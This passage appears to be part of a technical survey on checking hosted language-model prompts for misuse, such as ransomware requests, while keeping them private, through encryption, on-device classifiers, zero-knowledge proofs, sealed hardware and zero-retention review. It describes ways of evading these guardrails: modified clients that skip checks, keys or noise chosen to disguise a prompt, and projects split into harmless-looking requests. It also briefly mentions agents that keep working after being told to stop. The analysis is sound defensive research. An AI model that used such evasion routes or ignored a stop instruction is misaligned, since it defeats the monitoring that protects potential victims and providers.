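| System | Model | Processors | What was timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B | Several | Processing a prompt | 43 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Graphics processor | One new token | Under 100 seconds |
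| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | One new token, chosen by the server | 544 seconds |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | One new token | About 0.6 seconds |

Kanpak and Unat's server also needs 4,630 seconds to process the prompt, so a 16-token reply takes more than three and a half hours. Letting the client choose each token would save the server only 2.2% of its time per token, and the client would have to stay online throughout. The client could also interfere with the reply partway through, so keeping the whole process on the server is safer.

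De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* puts its speed at 1.7 tokens per second, so a 200-token reply takes about two minutes. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents. It estimates that a dollar would buy 2,800 tokens if several users shared one B200 processor. A 200-token reply would then cost about seven cents, not including any guardrail.

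The preview doesn't yet provide real privacy. Belfort explains that all users of the preview share one secret key, and that it has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it, including Belfort, so the company could screen the preview's traffic as plain text. This conflicts with a statement elsewhere by De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, that only the user holds the key. Some testers have used their own keys, and future versions will give every user or organisation their own key. For each key, the client has to upload about 45 GB of additional data, called evaluation keys, once, and the server has to store it.

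Bel-0's other limits would affect the choice of guardrail. It accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, and Llama Guard's instructions alone would probably exceed that. A probe on the model's hidden states would fit more easily because it needs no extra text. Bel-0 also sends its answer token by token, so the probe would have to finish within the first five seconds to avoid a delay.

Each Bel-0 conversation currently has one prompt and one answer, which rules out attacks spread over several turns. Belfort plans to support longer conversations, along with models of 27 and 70 billion parameters. Longer conversations would make those attacks possible, and Min and colleagues' three guardrails each let through at least 98.5% of them.

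## Checking on the user's device or checking the reply

Screening is simpler where the text is readable, because an ordinary classifier can run there. The user's device has the plain prompt before encoding it, and in some designs the host generates the reply in plain text. However, a malicious user can skip a check on their own device, and a host that reads replies learns a good deal about the prompts.

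### Screening before the transform

The client runs a classifier on the user's text, then transforms and sends the prompt only if the text passes. If the classifier blocks a request for ransomware, nothing leaves the device. The host learns only that each prompt it receives has passed, so honest users lose almost no privacy. The same classifier works with any transform and secret key because it runs before the text is transformed.

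Small classifiers don't need special hardware. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares five kinds of classifier that run on ordinary processors with larger classifiers, and concludes that most traffic can be checked without a graphics processor. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a local classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model, partly because sending prompts to an outside moderation service would expose them. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a similar filter for models that run entirely on the device.

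But a classifier on the user's device has to be small, which limits how good it can be. Prompt Guard is small enough for a phone, and it let through about 60% of attack prompts in the guardrail comparison described earlier.

If the classifier wrongly blocks the person building a ransomware detector, they see the block immediately and can send the request to the host in plain text for review. The host doesn't learn of blocked prompts unless the device reports them. A randomised report of each verdict could reveal persistent abuse with a small loss of privacy, but only if the client follows the reporting protocol.

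### Why a client can skip the check

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, defend scanning for child abuse images on users' devices, but they acknowledge that a modified client can show the scanner a harmless image and send a different one. This is possible because scanning and sending are separate actions on a device, whereas one upload triggers both when a server does the scanning. Similarly, a client could have the classifier check a question about gardening and then send a request for ransomware.

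One remedy is an attested client, where the device's hardware or operating system certifies the running app and the host rejects requests from modified versions. Levy and Robinson think a full app on a modern, high-end smartphone may be hard to modify without the service detecting it. They expect weaker protection on cheap devices, and they think a check that runs only in a browser is trivial to modify.

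Attestation would therefore suit a phone app better than an API, where customers send requests from programs they wrote themselves. Many people who ask for security code use an API this way.

Levy and Robinson also argue that on-device checks can still be useful even if some users modify their clients. When an adult tries to groom a child, for example, the child's device can run the check, and the child has no reason to disable it. That argument doesn't apply to requests for malware, because the only device involved belongs to the person making the request.

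### What a proof would have to show

A zero-knowledge proof could replace trust in the device. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that it knows a secret input satisfying a public rule, without revealing the input. Here the client would be the prover and the host the verifier. Let x be the prompt, k the client's key, r any random noise, T the transform and C the classifier. The host receives Z, and the client proves that it knows x, k and r such that

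Z = T(x, k, r) and C(x) = pass.

The proof has to tie three things together:

- **The prompt.** The x that passed the classifier must be the x inside Z. Otherwise the client could check the gardening question and send the other one.
- **The classifier.** C must be the exact version the host has chosen, including its threshold. Otherwise the client could use one that passes everything.
- **The transform.** T must be the transform that produced Z, with a key and noise that the client can't change to suit its story.

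The last of these is harder than it looks, because the meaning of an encoded prompt depends on the key. In AlienLM's toy example, "world cup" stands for "come here", but under a different secret vocabulary the same two tokens could stand for "plant roses". A client that could pick its key after sending a prompt could find a harmless meaning for many harmful prompts. It would therefore have to commit to a key in advance, using a short value that fixes the key without revealing it. It would also have to prove that the host's adapted model uses that key, because otherwise it could commit to one key and prompt the model with another. This second proof would cover the preparation of the whole model, but the client would need it only once per key.

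Noise creates a similar gap. A client that freely chooses the noise r can turn the vectors for a gardening question into the vectors for a ransomware request. To prevent this, the client could first commit to its prompt and a secret random number. The host would then send its own random number, and a fixed formula would determine the noise from the two random numbers.

Ciphertext mostly avoids these problems because a valid ciphertext decrypts to only one prompt under a given key. But a host that computes on ciphertext can already run the classifier itself, as HE-Guardrail does.

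Even a perfect proof shows only that the classifier passed the prompt. The client needs a copy of the classifier to run it, so a malicious user can study its mistakes in private, with no limit on attempts. The proof would also have to cover the whole conversation to catch requests that build up over several messages.

### What such proofs cost

No published system appears to prove that a client's hidden prompt passed a safety check. Most research on proofs for language models addresses the opposite problem, a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than it advertises. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) has the provider prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights to auditors, but the provider still sees the prompt in plain text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also has the provider produce the proof.

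To adapt such a system, a designer would have to swap the roles. The client would generate the proof on its own hardware, the prompt would be secret, and both sides would know the classifier's weights. The proof would also have to cover the transform. A transform that only relabels tokens should add little work, but the network that Roopa and Roopa trained for Qwen has 55.6 million parameters, about two-thirds as many as Prompt Guard.

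*Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (Watanabe and Uchikoshi, 2025) is the nearest existing example. An institution such as a bank uses ten private answers to sort a customer into one of four risk categories, and proves that it followed fixed rules. The customer then gives a chatbot the category and the proof, but not the answers. This shows that a chatbot service can check a classification without seeing the private data behind it. But the rules are far simpler than a language classifier, and the proof is not linked to what the customer then asks.

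*Bionetta* (2025), a company's technical report, comes closest to the hardware a prompt check would use, since its proofs run on the user's phone. It keeps the input private and requires public weights, which is what a prompt check needs, but its example is a small image classifier. The table compares its resource use with that of other systems, including zkGPT, whose result comes from *Sable* (2026), and with a test from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

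| System | What it proves | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bionetta* | Image classifier on a 28 × 28 image | Phone, up to 3 GB of memory | Under 30 seconds |
| Watanabe and Uchikoshi | Rules applied to ten answers | Server CPU | 48–68 seconds |
| Watanabe and Uchikoshi | The same rules | One A100 | 1.45 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 16-core CPU | 21.8 seconds |
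| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 104 seconds |
| Wang | GPT-2 Small (projected) | 12 graphics processors | About 2 minutes |
| Song | Samples of a run of Qwen3-0.6B | Graphics processor | 450 seconds |

GPT-2 is only slightly larger than Prompt Guard, so these figures suggest that proving a run of a small language classifier takes between 20 seconds and two minutes on a powerful computer. A phone would take longer. The host has little work to do, since Song's program checks a proof in about 10 milliseconds.

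Server processors can generate proofs much faster on large models. *Sable* takes at most 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 50-token prompt and an 86-million-parameter classifier would need about 3 milliseconds. The real time would be much longer, because fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the time for small models, and hiding the input, which *Sable*'s proofs don't yet do, would add more. Still, proving each prompt would probably become practical for companies with their own servers well before it did for phone users.

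Song saves work by checking only random samples of the computation. At the default setting, the provider could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass the check. Sampling may be enough to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but a single false step could turn a "block" verdict into a "pass", so a client's proof would have to cover every step.

Using a simpler classifier is the most realistic way to reduce the computation needed for the proof. In *Bionetta*'s method, multiplying by fixed public weights adds almost nothing to the proof, and most of the computation comes from the non-linear steps between layers. A linear classifier that scores the words in a prompt could therefore be practical on a phone. But a classifier that ignores word order might recognize that a prompt is about ransomware and still confuse the criminal's request with the defender's.

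### The debate over scanning on users' devices

Governments and technology companies have argued for years about scanning private messages on people's phones before encryption, mainly to find child abuse images. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call this scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". They warn that it adds security weaknesses to every device, that knowledgeable offenders can evade it, and that only policy decisions would stop governments from extending it to other material.

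Levy and Robinson reply that designers can make such an extension visible. The organisation that keeps the list of illegal images could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that list, tie every scan to that version and let outsiders audit the contents. A proof tied to a fixed classifier would give users similar protection, since the host couldn't switch classifiers unnoticed. But a neural network is harder to audit than a list of images, because nobody can list everything it would block.

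Abelson and colleagues also object that scanning turns a device against its owner, whereas antivirus software protects the owner. Levy and Robinson answer that antivirus and fraud-detection tools sometimes incriminate the user too. The objection is weaker against a prompt check that sends nothing when a prompt fails, because the device doesn't report anyone.

*When PETs misbehave* (2023) argues that scanning can violate privacy even if the data stays on the device and the encryption remains intact. Its examples concern messages between people, which no third party would otherwise read, whereas a hosted model normally receives the prompt in plain text. A local check that keeps the words hidden therefore gives users more privacy than they usually have, but it would be a new restriction for someone who already uses a private service with no check.

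Errors are another concern. Nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter in September 2025 against the European Union's proposed scanning law, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. In an extract in Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, the signatories say that current detectors would make an unacceptable number of errors across hundreds of millions of users. Malware requests are probably no easier to classify, but with a pass-only check, a false alarm leads to a refused request rather than a report about the user.

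The critics have largely prevailed on encrypted messages in Europe. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that, as of late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law. Interim rules that last until April 2028 also exclude it. Both concern child abuse material, so they don't settle whether a company may check prompts for malware on its customers' devices.

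### Reading the reply

A host that can read the reply, as in the Qwen design, doesn't need to trust the device, because a malicious client can't skip a check on the reply. Code can also show its purpose more clearly than a short request does, since a program that locks files and displays a ransom demand looks different from one that watches for such behaviour. An existing reply classifier should work without changes, but Roopa and Roopa did not test one, so its accuracy on output from transformed prompts is unknown.

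The main limit is that harm can depend on context the host doesn't have. A program that encrypts a folder could be part of ransomware or a backup tool. A reply such as "Yes, but change the third step" means little without the question. An exchange classifier like Anthropic's would catch more of these cases, but it needs the prompt as well as the reply.

The host could recover some context by adding an ordinary instruction after the altered vectors, asking its own model whether the prompt requests malware, and reading the one-word answer. This might work because the transform is designed so that the model can still interpret the prompt. Roopa and Roopa did not test the idea, and the answers would probably be least reliable on borderline requests. It would also endanger privacy, because a curious host could just as easily ask the model to repeat the prompt.

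As in plain-text screening, an alarm may also come too late. The host could hold the whole reply until the check finishes, but *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) notes that this delays the first word. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token program would start to appear after eight seconds instead of almost at once. Releasing the reply in checked blocks would shorten the wait, but each block of a harmful reply might look harmless on its own.

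### What replies reveal about prompts

A host can read any private details that a reply repeats, and it can also reconstruct prompts from replies that don't repeat them. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to generate text backwards. Given a reply, the model predicts the token that came before it, then the one before that, until it has produced a likely prompt. The method needs only one reply and no access to the weights of the model that wrote it.

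The team tested it on 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using replies from two models. The table shows the scores out of 100.

| Model that wrote the reply | Exact match | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 64.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 17 | 84 |

The exact-match score probably counts individual tokens rather than whole prompts, because the Qwen reconstructions scored only 63.6 for token overlap, and that score can't be lower than the share of perfectly recovered prompts. The Llama result matters more for privacy because the reconstructions kept most of the meaning even when they got most of the words wrong. The experiment used small models and short prompts of the kind the backward model had trained on. Long, detailed prompts would be harder to recover, since a reply rarely reflects every detail.

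Replies can even carry traces of facts that they never mention. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them not to reveal it. The team then asked the models for unrelated text and trained a decoder to guess the number from the replies. The decoder did best on Claude Opus 4.6, where it recovered 82% of four-digit numbers exactly. One likely cause is that a model told to protect a value avoids using it elsewhere, and its absence can be detected.

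The 82% result is limited in scope. The decoder needs many replies and works only when the instructions single out a particular value for protection. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable when the value had four or more digits. In a test on ordinary facts about users, such as health conditions and financial events, a trained decoder detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. A language model that only read the text for clues detected 8.2% at the same false-positive rate.

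The need for many replies offers little protection in the Qwen design. The host keeps the altered vectors and runs the model, so it can generate any number of replies to the same prompt without the client knowing.

### When the design hides the reply too

Hiding the reply closes these leaks but also removes the host's most dependable check. Designs differ in what they leave the host to read.

| Design | Reply as the host sees it | Where a reply check could run |
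|---|---|---|
| Qwen transform, Stained Glass Transform, PPFT | Plain text | On the host |
| AlienLM, AloePri | Scrambled tokens | On the client, after decoding |
| NOIR | Vectors that the client turns into code | On the client |
| Homomorphic encryption | Ciphertext | On the host, in encrypted form |

A malicious client could skip every option in the last three rows except the encrypted one, which HE-Guardrail leaves out because it adds delay.

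In the other two rows, checking replies on the client is weaker than checking prompts there. The host can demand proof that a prompt passed before it does any work, but the client can't prove anything about a reply until it already has the reply. The host could refuse to answer the next message until the client proved that the last reply had passed. That might interrupt a long project, but it wouldn't stop someone who needed only one working piece of ransomware and had no reason to send another message.

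## Checking requests inside sealed hardware

A malicious user can skip a check on their own device, and a host that runs the check in the ordinary way has to read everyone's prompts. Sealed hardware avoids both problems by running the check on the host's machine, where users can't interfere with it, but in a protected part designed to keep the host's staff out. The prompt travels there encrypted, and the guardrail and the model then work on ordinary text.

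Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, and OpenAI began testing one in November 2026.

Noisy embeddings and secret vocabularies are meant to make the prompt unreadable to the machine that runs the model. With sealed hardware, that machine has the text, and privacy depends on who can get into it. This makes screening much easier, but a failure can be worse, because someone who gets inside the sealed area can read every prompt that passes through. Partly undoing a noisy transform reveals only some of the words.

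### What the hardware seals off

The most complete public account of the design is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular). The paper sets out principles for building such a system but does not describe a running service.

The paper starts from the premise that a model needs full access to its input, output and weights. It considers homomorphic encryption too immature for this work, so something has to hold the prompt in plain form. The hardware keeps the prompt in sealed memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read, and it turns off the debugging tools that would let an operator watch a program run.

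Early versions of this hardware had little memory and needed specially written software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. Newer versions seal a whole virtual machine, which behaves much like any other, so a provider can move an existing guardrail inside without rewriting it.

Language models also need graphics processors, which are separate from the main processor. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own sealed mode. In one design, only the graphics processor can decrypt the prompt, so the guardrail has to run there alongside the model. In another, a sealed area on the main processor decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again and sends it to a sealed area on the graphics processor. This design could let a small text classifier check the prompt on the main processor before the model starts.

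### Attestation step by step

Before sending a prompt, the client needs evidence that it is talking to a sealed machine running the expected program. Attestation provides this evidence using fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

1. The provider publishes the fingerprints of its software, ideally along with the source code.
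2. As the machine starts, a security chip takes the fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, from the first start-up code to the program that serves the model. The chip combines each fingerprint with a running value: new value = H(old value, next fingerprint), where H is the fingerprint function.
3. The program inside creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can open it, and the private key never leaves the sealed area.
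4. The hardware puts the running values and the public key into a document and signs it with a key that the operator can't use.
5. The client, or a verification service that it trusts, checks the signature and compares the values with the published ones.
6. If everything matches, the client uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the prompt.

The formula in the second step makes tampering detectable. If the provider adds a line that copies every prompt to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes, and so does the final running value. Software that loads later can change the value again but can't restore the expected one.

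The fourth step ties the key to the evidence. Otherwise, an operator could show the client genuine evidence from a sealed machine along with a key that belongs to an ordinary machine.

Real systems order and divide these steps differently. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that connects a laptop to a cloud model. The prototype creates a new key for each session and exchanges keys before checking the attestation. Intel Trust Authority, an outside verifier, examines the evidence for Model Vault Encrypted, a service from the AI company Cohere. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the verifier also confirms that the encryption key belongs to the sealed environment, so a customer can check the result before sending data. Google Cloud supplies matching client and server software so that developers don't have to build the connection themselves.

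Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant in which a key service outside the machine holds the decryption key and releases it only if the machine passes attestation. A customer could use this to let one approved program read stored conversations.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. If the published program copied prompts to a disk, every fingerprint would still match. To catch this, somebody has to read the code and trace where the data goes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this audit as an optional feature, and warn that without it the user has to trust the model's owner as well as the hardware.

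### Where the guardrail sits

The guardrail runs after the machine decrypts the prompt and before it encrypts the reply, so every automatic check described for plain text, from prompt classifiers to probes, could be applied to a request for ransomware.

Because the classifiers receive the same text and the model computes the same hidden states as in an ordinary service, detection should be equally good, and the classifiers would make the same mistakes.

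The program inside the sealed hardware can act on the result of a check immediately, unlike a server that computes on ciphertext. It can stop a harmful reply partway or send only suspicious requests to a larger classifier.

Attestation also helps the model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the owner to be able to confirm that only an authorised program can open the model's weights. If that program includes the guardrail, a cloud company that hosts the model can't run it with the guardrail removed. The client can also confirm which guardrail is reading its prompts. A zero-knowledge proof could provide similar assurances without requiring trust in a chip, but MIRI notes that proving which model produced an output slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

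The guardrail's code is harder to publish than the rest of the program. If the provider releases the classifier's weights, attackers can study its mistakes in private. The provider can instead publish a fingerprint of the weights, which would let users confirm that the classifier hadn't changed, but they wouldn't know what it flags.

### What may leave the machine

The reply leaves the hardware encrypted, but the host can still see the timing and size of the traffic. The program inside determines what else the host can see. It could send no information about misuse, only a flag, a flag with a category, or the whole conversation.

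Designers can limit how much information an alert carries by fixing its possible values in the attested code. An alert that names one of eight categories and one of four severity levels has 32 possible values, so it carries at most 5 bits of information. A 50-token prompt in Qwen's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens could carry up to about 900 bits.

Even a one-bit alert can be intrusive, because it can reveal to the host that a customer has criticised the government. Users therefore need to know what each alert category means. They also need to know how often the system sends alerts, since many alerts about one account can add up to a detailed picture of the customer.

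### Linking requests without giving staff the text

Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it won't keep their prompts or its replies after it responds. The automatic checks compatible with this promise looked at each exchange separately. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an addition called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related exchanges.

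The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI also wants to detect people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, and AI agents that keep working after a user has told them to stop.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) outlines a process in which the customer's prompts and replies stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems examine related exchanges in the stored content. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to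 act against the account.

The text therefore still exists, although OpenAI's staff can't read it. Detecting misuse over time requires some kind of memory, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report.

A simpler system could remember only a number. Suppose a sealed program gives each request a suspicion score s between 0 and 1 and updates a total T for the account:

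new T = 0.9 × old T + s

If a customer's requests all scored 0.05, their total would never pass 0.5, while a customer whose requests all scored 0.4 would pass 2 on the seventh request. The system could raise an alarm at 2 without storing any of the requests' text.

But this system scores each request before the later ones arrive. If someone divided a ransomware project into ordinary programming tasks, each might score only 0.05, and the total would stay low. A classifier would have to process the earlier requests together with the later ones to recognise the project. Storing embeddings or hidden states instead of text would offer little extra privacy, since the words can be recovered from either.

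The hard part is letting software read the stored text without letting staff read it too. Sealed hardware with conditional key release would be a natural solution, but OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the summary of a 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety guardrails "without making routine human access the default".

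The announcement also leaves out how the system decides that requests are related, which categories it uses, how often it is wrong and how long customers must keep their records. It mentions people who coordinate across accounts, but not how the system would link accounts whose records belong to different customers. OpenAI has since published a white paper on the system.

Private Inference, the sealed-hardware service, came later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the test on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of business customers is taking part and that OpenAI is adding computing capacity but has given no date for general release. The service is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI packages it with Private Safety Processing as Private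 Intelligence. Private Inference is meant to keep staff away from prompts while the model runs, and Private Safety Processing is meant to do so during safety review.

### Providers that keep text for review

Anthropic initially kept business customers' data for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's approach. Anthropic reasoned that serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it isn't enough. It also wanted to detect criminals using stolen customer credentials, which may show up only as a change in an account's normal behaviour.

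Many customers accepted the reasoning, but those in regulated industries found the policy hard to comply with. Some have rules about who may see legal material or drug safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative the company announced in September 2026. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

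| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read a flagged case | Where alerts go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's new safeguards, with every option on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys | The customer | Full alert to the customer, category and severity to OpenAI |

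Customers choose each of Anthropic's options separately, so a customer that turns on only its own storage might still have Anthropic's staff review flagged cases. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. The announcement describes control over storage, keys and review but doesn't mention sealed hardware.

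The two companies' plans are now much closer than they were in August. An important difference is that OpenAI has committed to receiving a limited signal itself, while Anthropic describes sending flags to the customer and doesn't specify what, if anything, it receives.

Keeping text also has legal risks. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. The essay argues that a provider that can't access its users' queries can't be forced to hand them over. But if the customer keeps the records, a court could still order the customer to produce them.

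### Could the alerts widen into surveillance?

As with scanning on phones, one worry is that governments could extend the checks to other material. If someone added a category for political opinions, the hardware would protect the new program just as well as the old one.

OpenAI's promise already has one exception. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for staff to review, even for customers with zero retention. This exception is narrow and public, but it shows that a privacy design can include a way to release content when the law requires it.

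Attestation would at least make such a change visible, much as a published fingerprint would reveal a change to a list of illegal images. A public log of the program's fingerprints would let outsiders see when the change took effect. An ordinary provider can change its monitoring without leaving this evidence.

How much this helps depends on how clients handle updates, which guardrails need often because abuse changes. A client that accepts every version the provider signs would also accept the one with the new category, while one that requires a review of each version would lose access whenever the reviewers fell behind. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges. As a compromise, the provider might reasonably be allowed to update the classifier freely while the list of categories is fixed in separate code that rarely changes. Even then, a retrained classifier could start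 applying an old category to new kinds of request.

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object to relying on sealed servers for private messages. End-to-end encryption helps guarantee mathematically that a messaging company can't read its users' messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a phone, but larger models often have to run on the company's servers.

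The objection is strongest for messages that no company could previously read. If one member of a group chat asks an AI feature to summarise it, the feature may send everyone's messages to a server, including those of people who never agreed to this. The objection is weaker for prompts, because a hosted model ordinarily receives them as readable text. Sealed hardware protects them better than that, even if it falls short of end-to-end encryption.

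### Trusting the chip and the code

The system depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Anyone who obtained the key could forge attestations for an unsealed machine, and clients couldn't tell. Users can't easily check that the key hasn't leaked or that the hardware measures the software correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the cloud provider must guarantee both.

Recent failures had more ordinary causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews several incidents at smaller companies. In one investigation, the security researcher HD Moore placed fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, including Phala, which runs only sealed-hardware services. Phala's breached server had been running in a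 development mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker had also got into a system outside the sealed area.

At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker exploited software flaws in early November to run malicious code. Some of the flaws were in software inside the sealed area. The hardware verified the program and kept the operator out, as designed, but the program itself was vulnerable.

These cases don't show that sealed hardware is less secure than an ordinary server. One of the three disconnected companies was a sealed-hardware provider, which is a high share given Miller's estimate that such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, but three companies is a tiny sample. Miller also concludes that the hardware, properly used, should have stopped the breach at Phala.

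The record of outside review is more worrying, because attestation relies on people examining the code. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services, in 2025, and no programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in it. Volunteers had noticed part of NEAR AI's weakness months before the attack but missed the steps that made it exploitable. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a different flaw that could have let an insider at the reseller Venice read users' replies.

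Large companies can afford better audits, but their systems are also more complicated. A guardrail gives auditors more code to check, because it also reads the plain text. Sealing a whole virtual machine makes it easy to move existing software inside, but it also adds to what auditors must check. A small classifier that can send only a fixed set of alerts would be easier to audit than a large review system with access to weeks of conversations.

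### Contesting an alert

Suppose the system flags a security company that is building a ransomware detector. The company can read the full alert and examine its own records. If OpenAI restricts the company's account, it can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations.

This is better than what a Tinfoil user faces when a chat triggers a bare flag, since Tinfoil doesn't even learn the category. But to appeal, the security company must give up the privacy it was promised, and its conversations might contain a client's code or details of an unfixed flaw. It could try sharing only selected messages, but OpenAI might then wonder what the others contained. Tetali names appeals as another challenge.

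Large organisations are better placed to do this work. A bank has security staff who can read alerts and check them against other records, but a two-person start-up may have nobody to do so. Most alerts will be false if misuse is as rare as it is in ordinary traffic. Gogia argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. OpenAI's system is limited to eligible business and API customers, so it doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT on their own accounts.

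### When the customer is the suspect

Letting customers investigate works well when their interests match the provider's. An employer wants to know if an employee is using its account to write ransomware, or if someone has stolen its credentials. The employer can also identify the person and ask what they were doing, which the provider usually can't.

If the customer is the criminal, the full alert goes to the person who made the request. That person has no reason to share the evidence and may learn which requests attracted attention. Under Anthropic's arrangement, a flag sent only to such a customer would achieve nothing. The category and severity that OpenAI receives give it some basis for acting, but its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is right, so they must choose between suspending a customer who may be innocent and leaving a dangerous account open.

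The provider may have other evidence to weigh alongside an alert, such as who pays for the account, whether the customer has passed an identity check and how many alerts the account has produced. It could also ask a flagged customer to share the conversation, and restrict their access to security-related help if they refused. Such requests would pressure innocent customers to give up their privacy too, so the provider would need to reserve them for repeated or severe alerts.

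As with encoded prompts, engineers can't search real conversations for attacks that the guardrail missed. But they could run a new classifier beside the old one inside the sealed area and compare how many alerts each raises, which they couldn't do if the verdicts were encrypted. If the new one raised twice as many, though, they couldn't tell from the count alone whether it had found more criminals or flagged more people building ransomware detectors.
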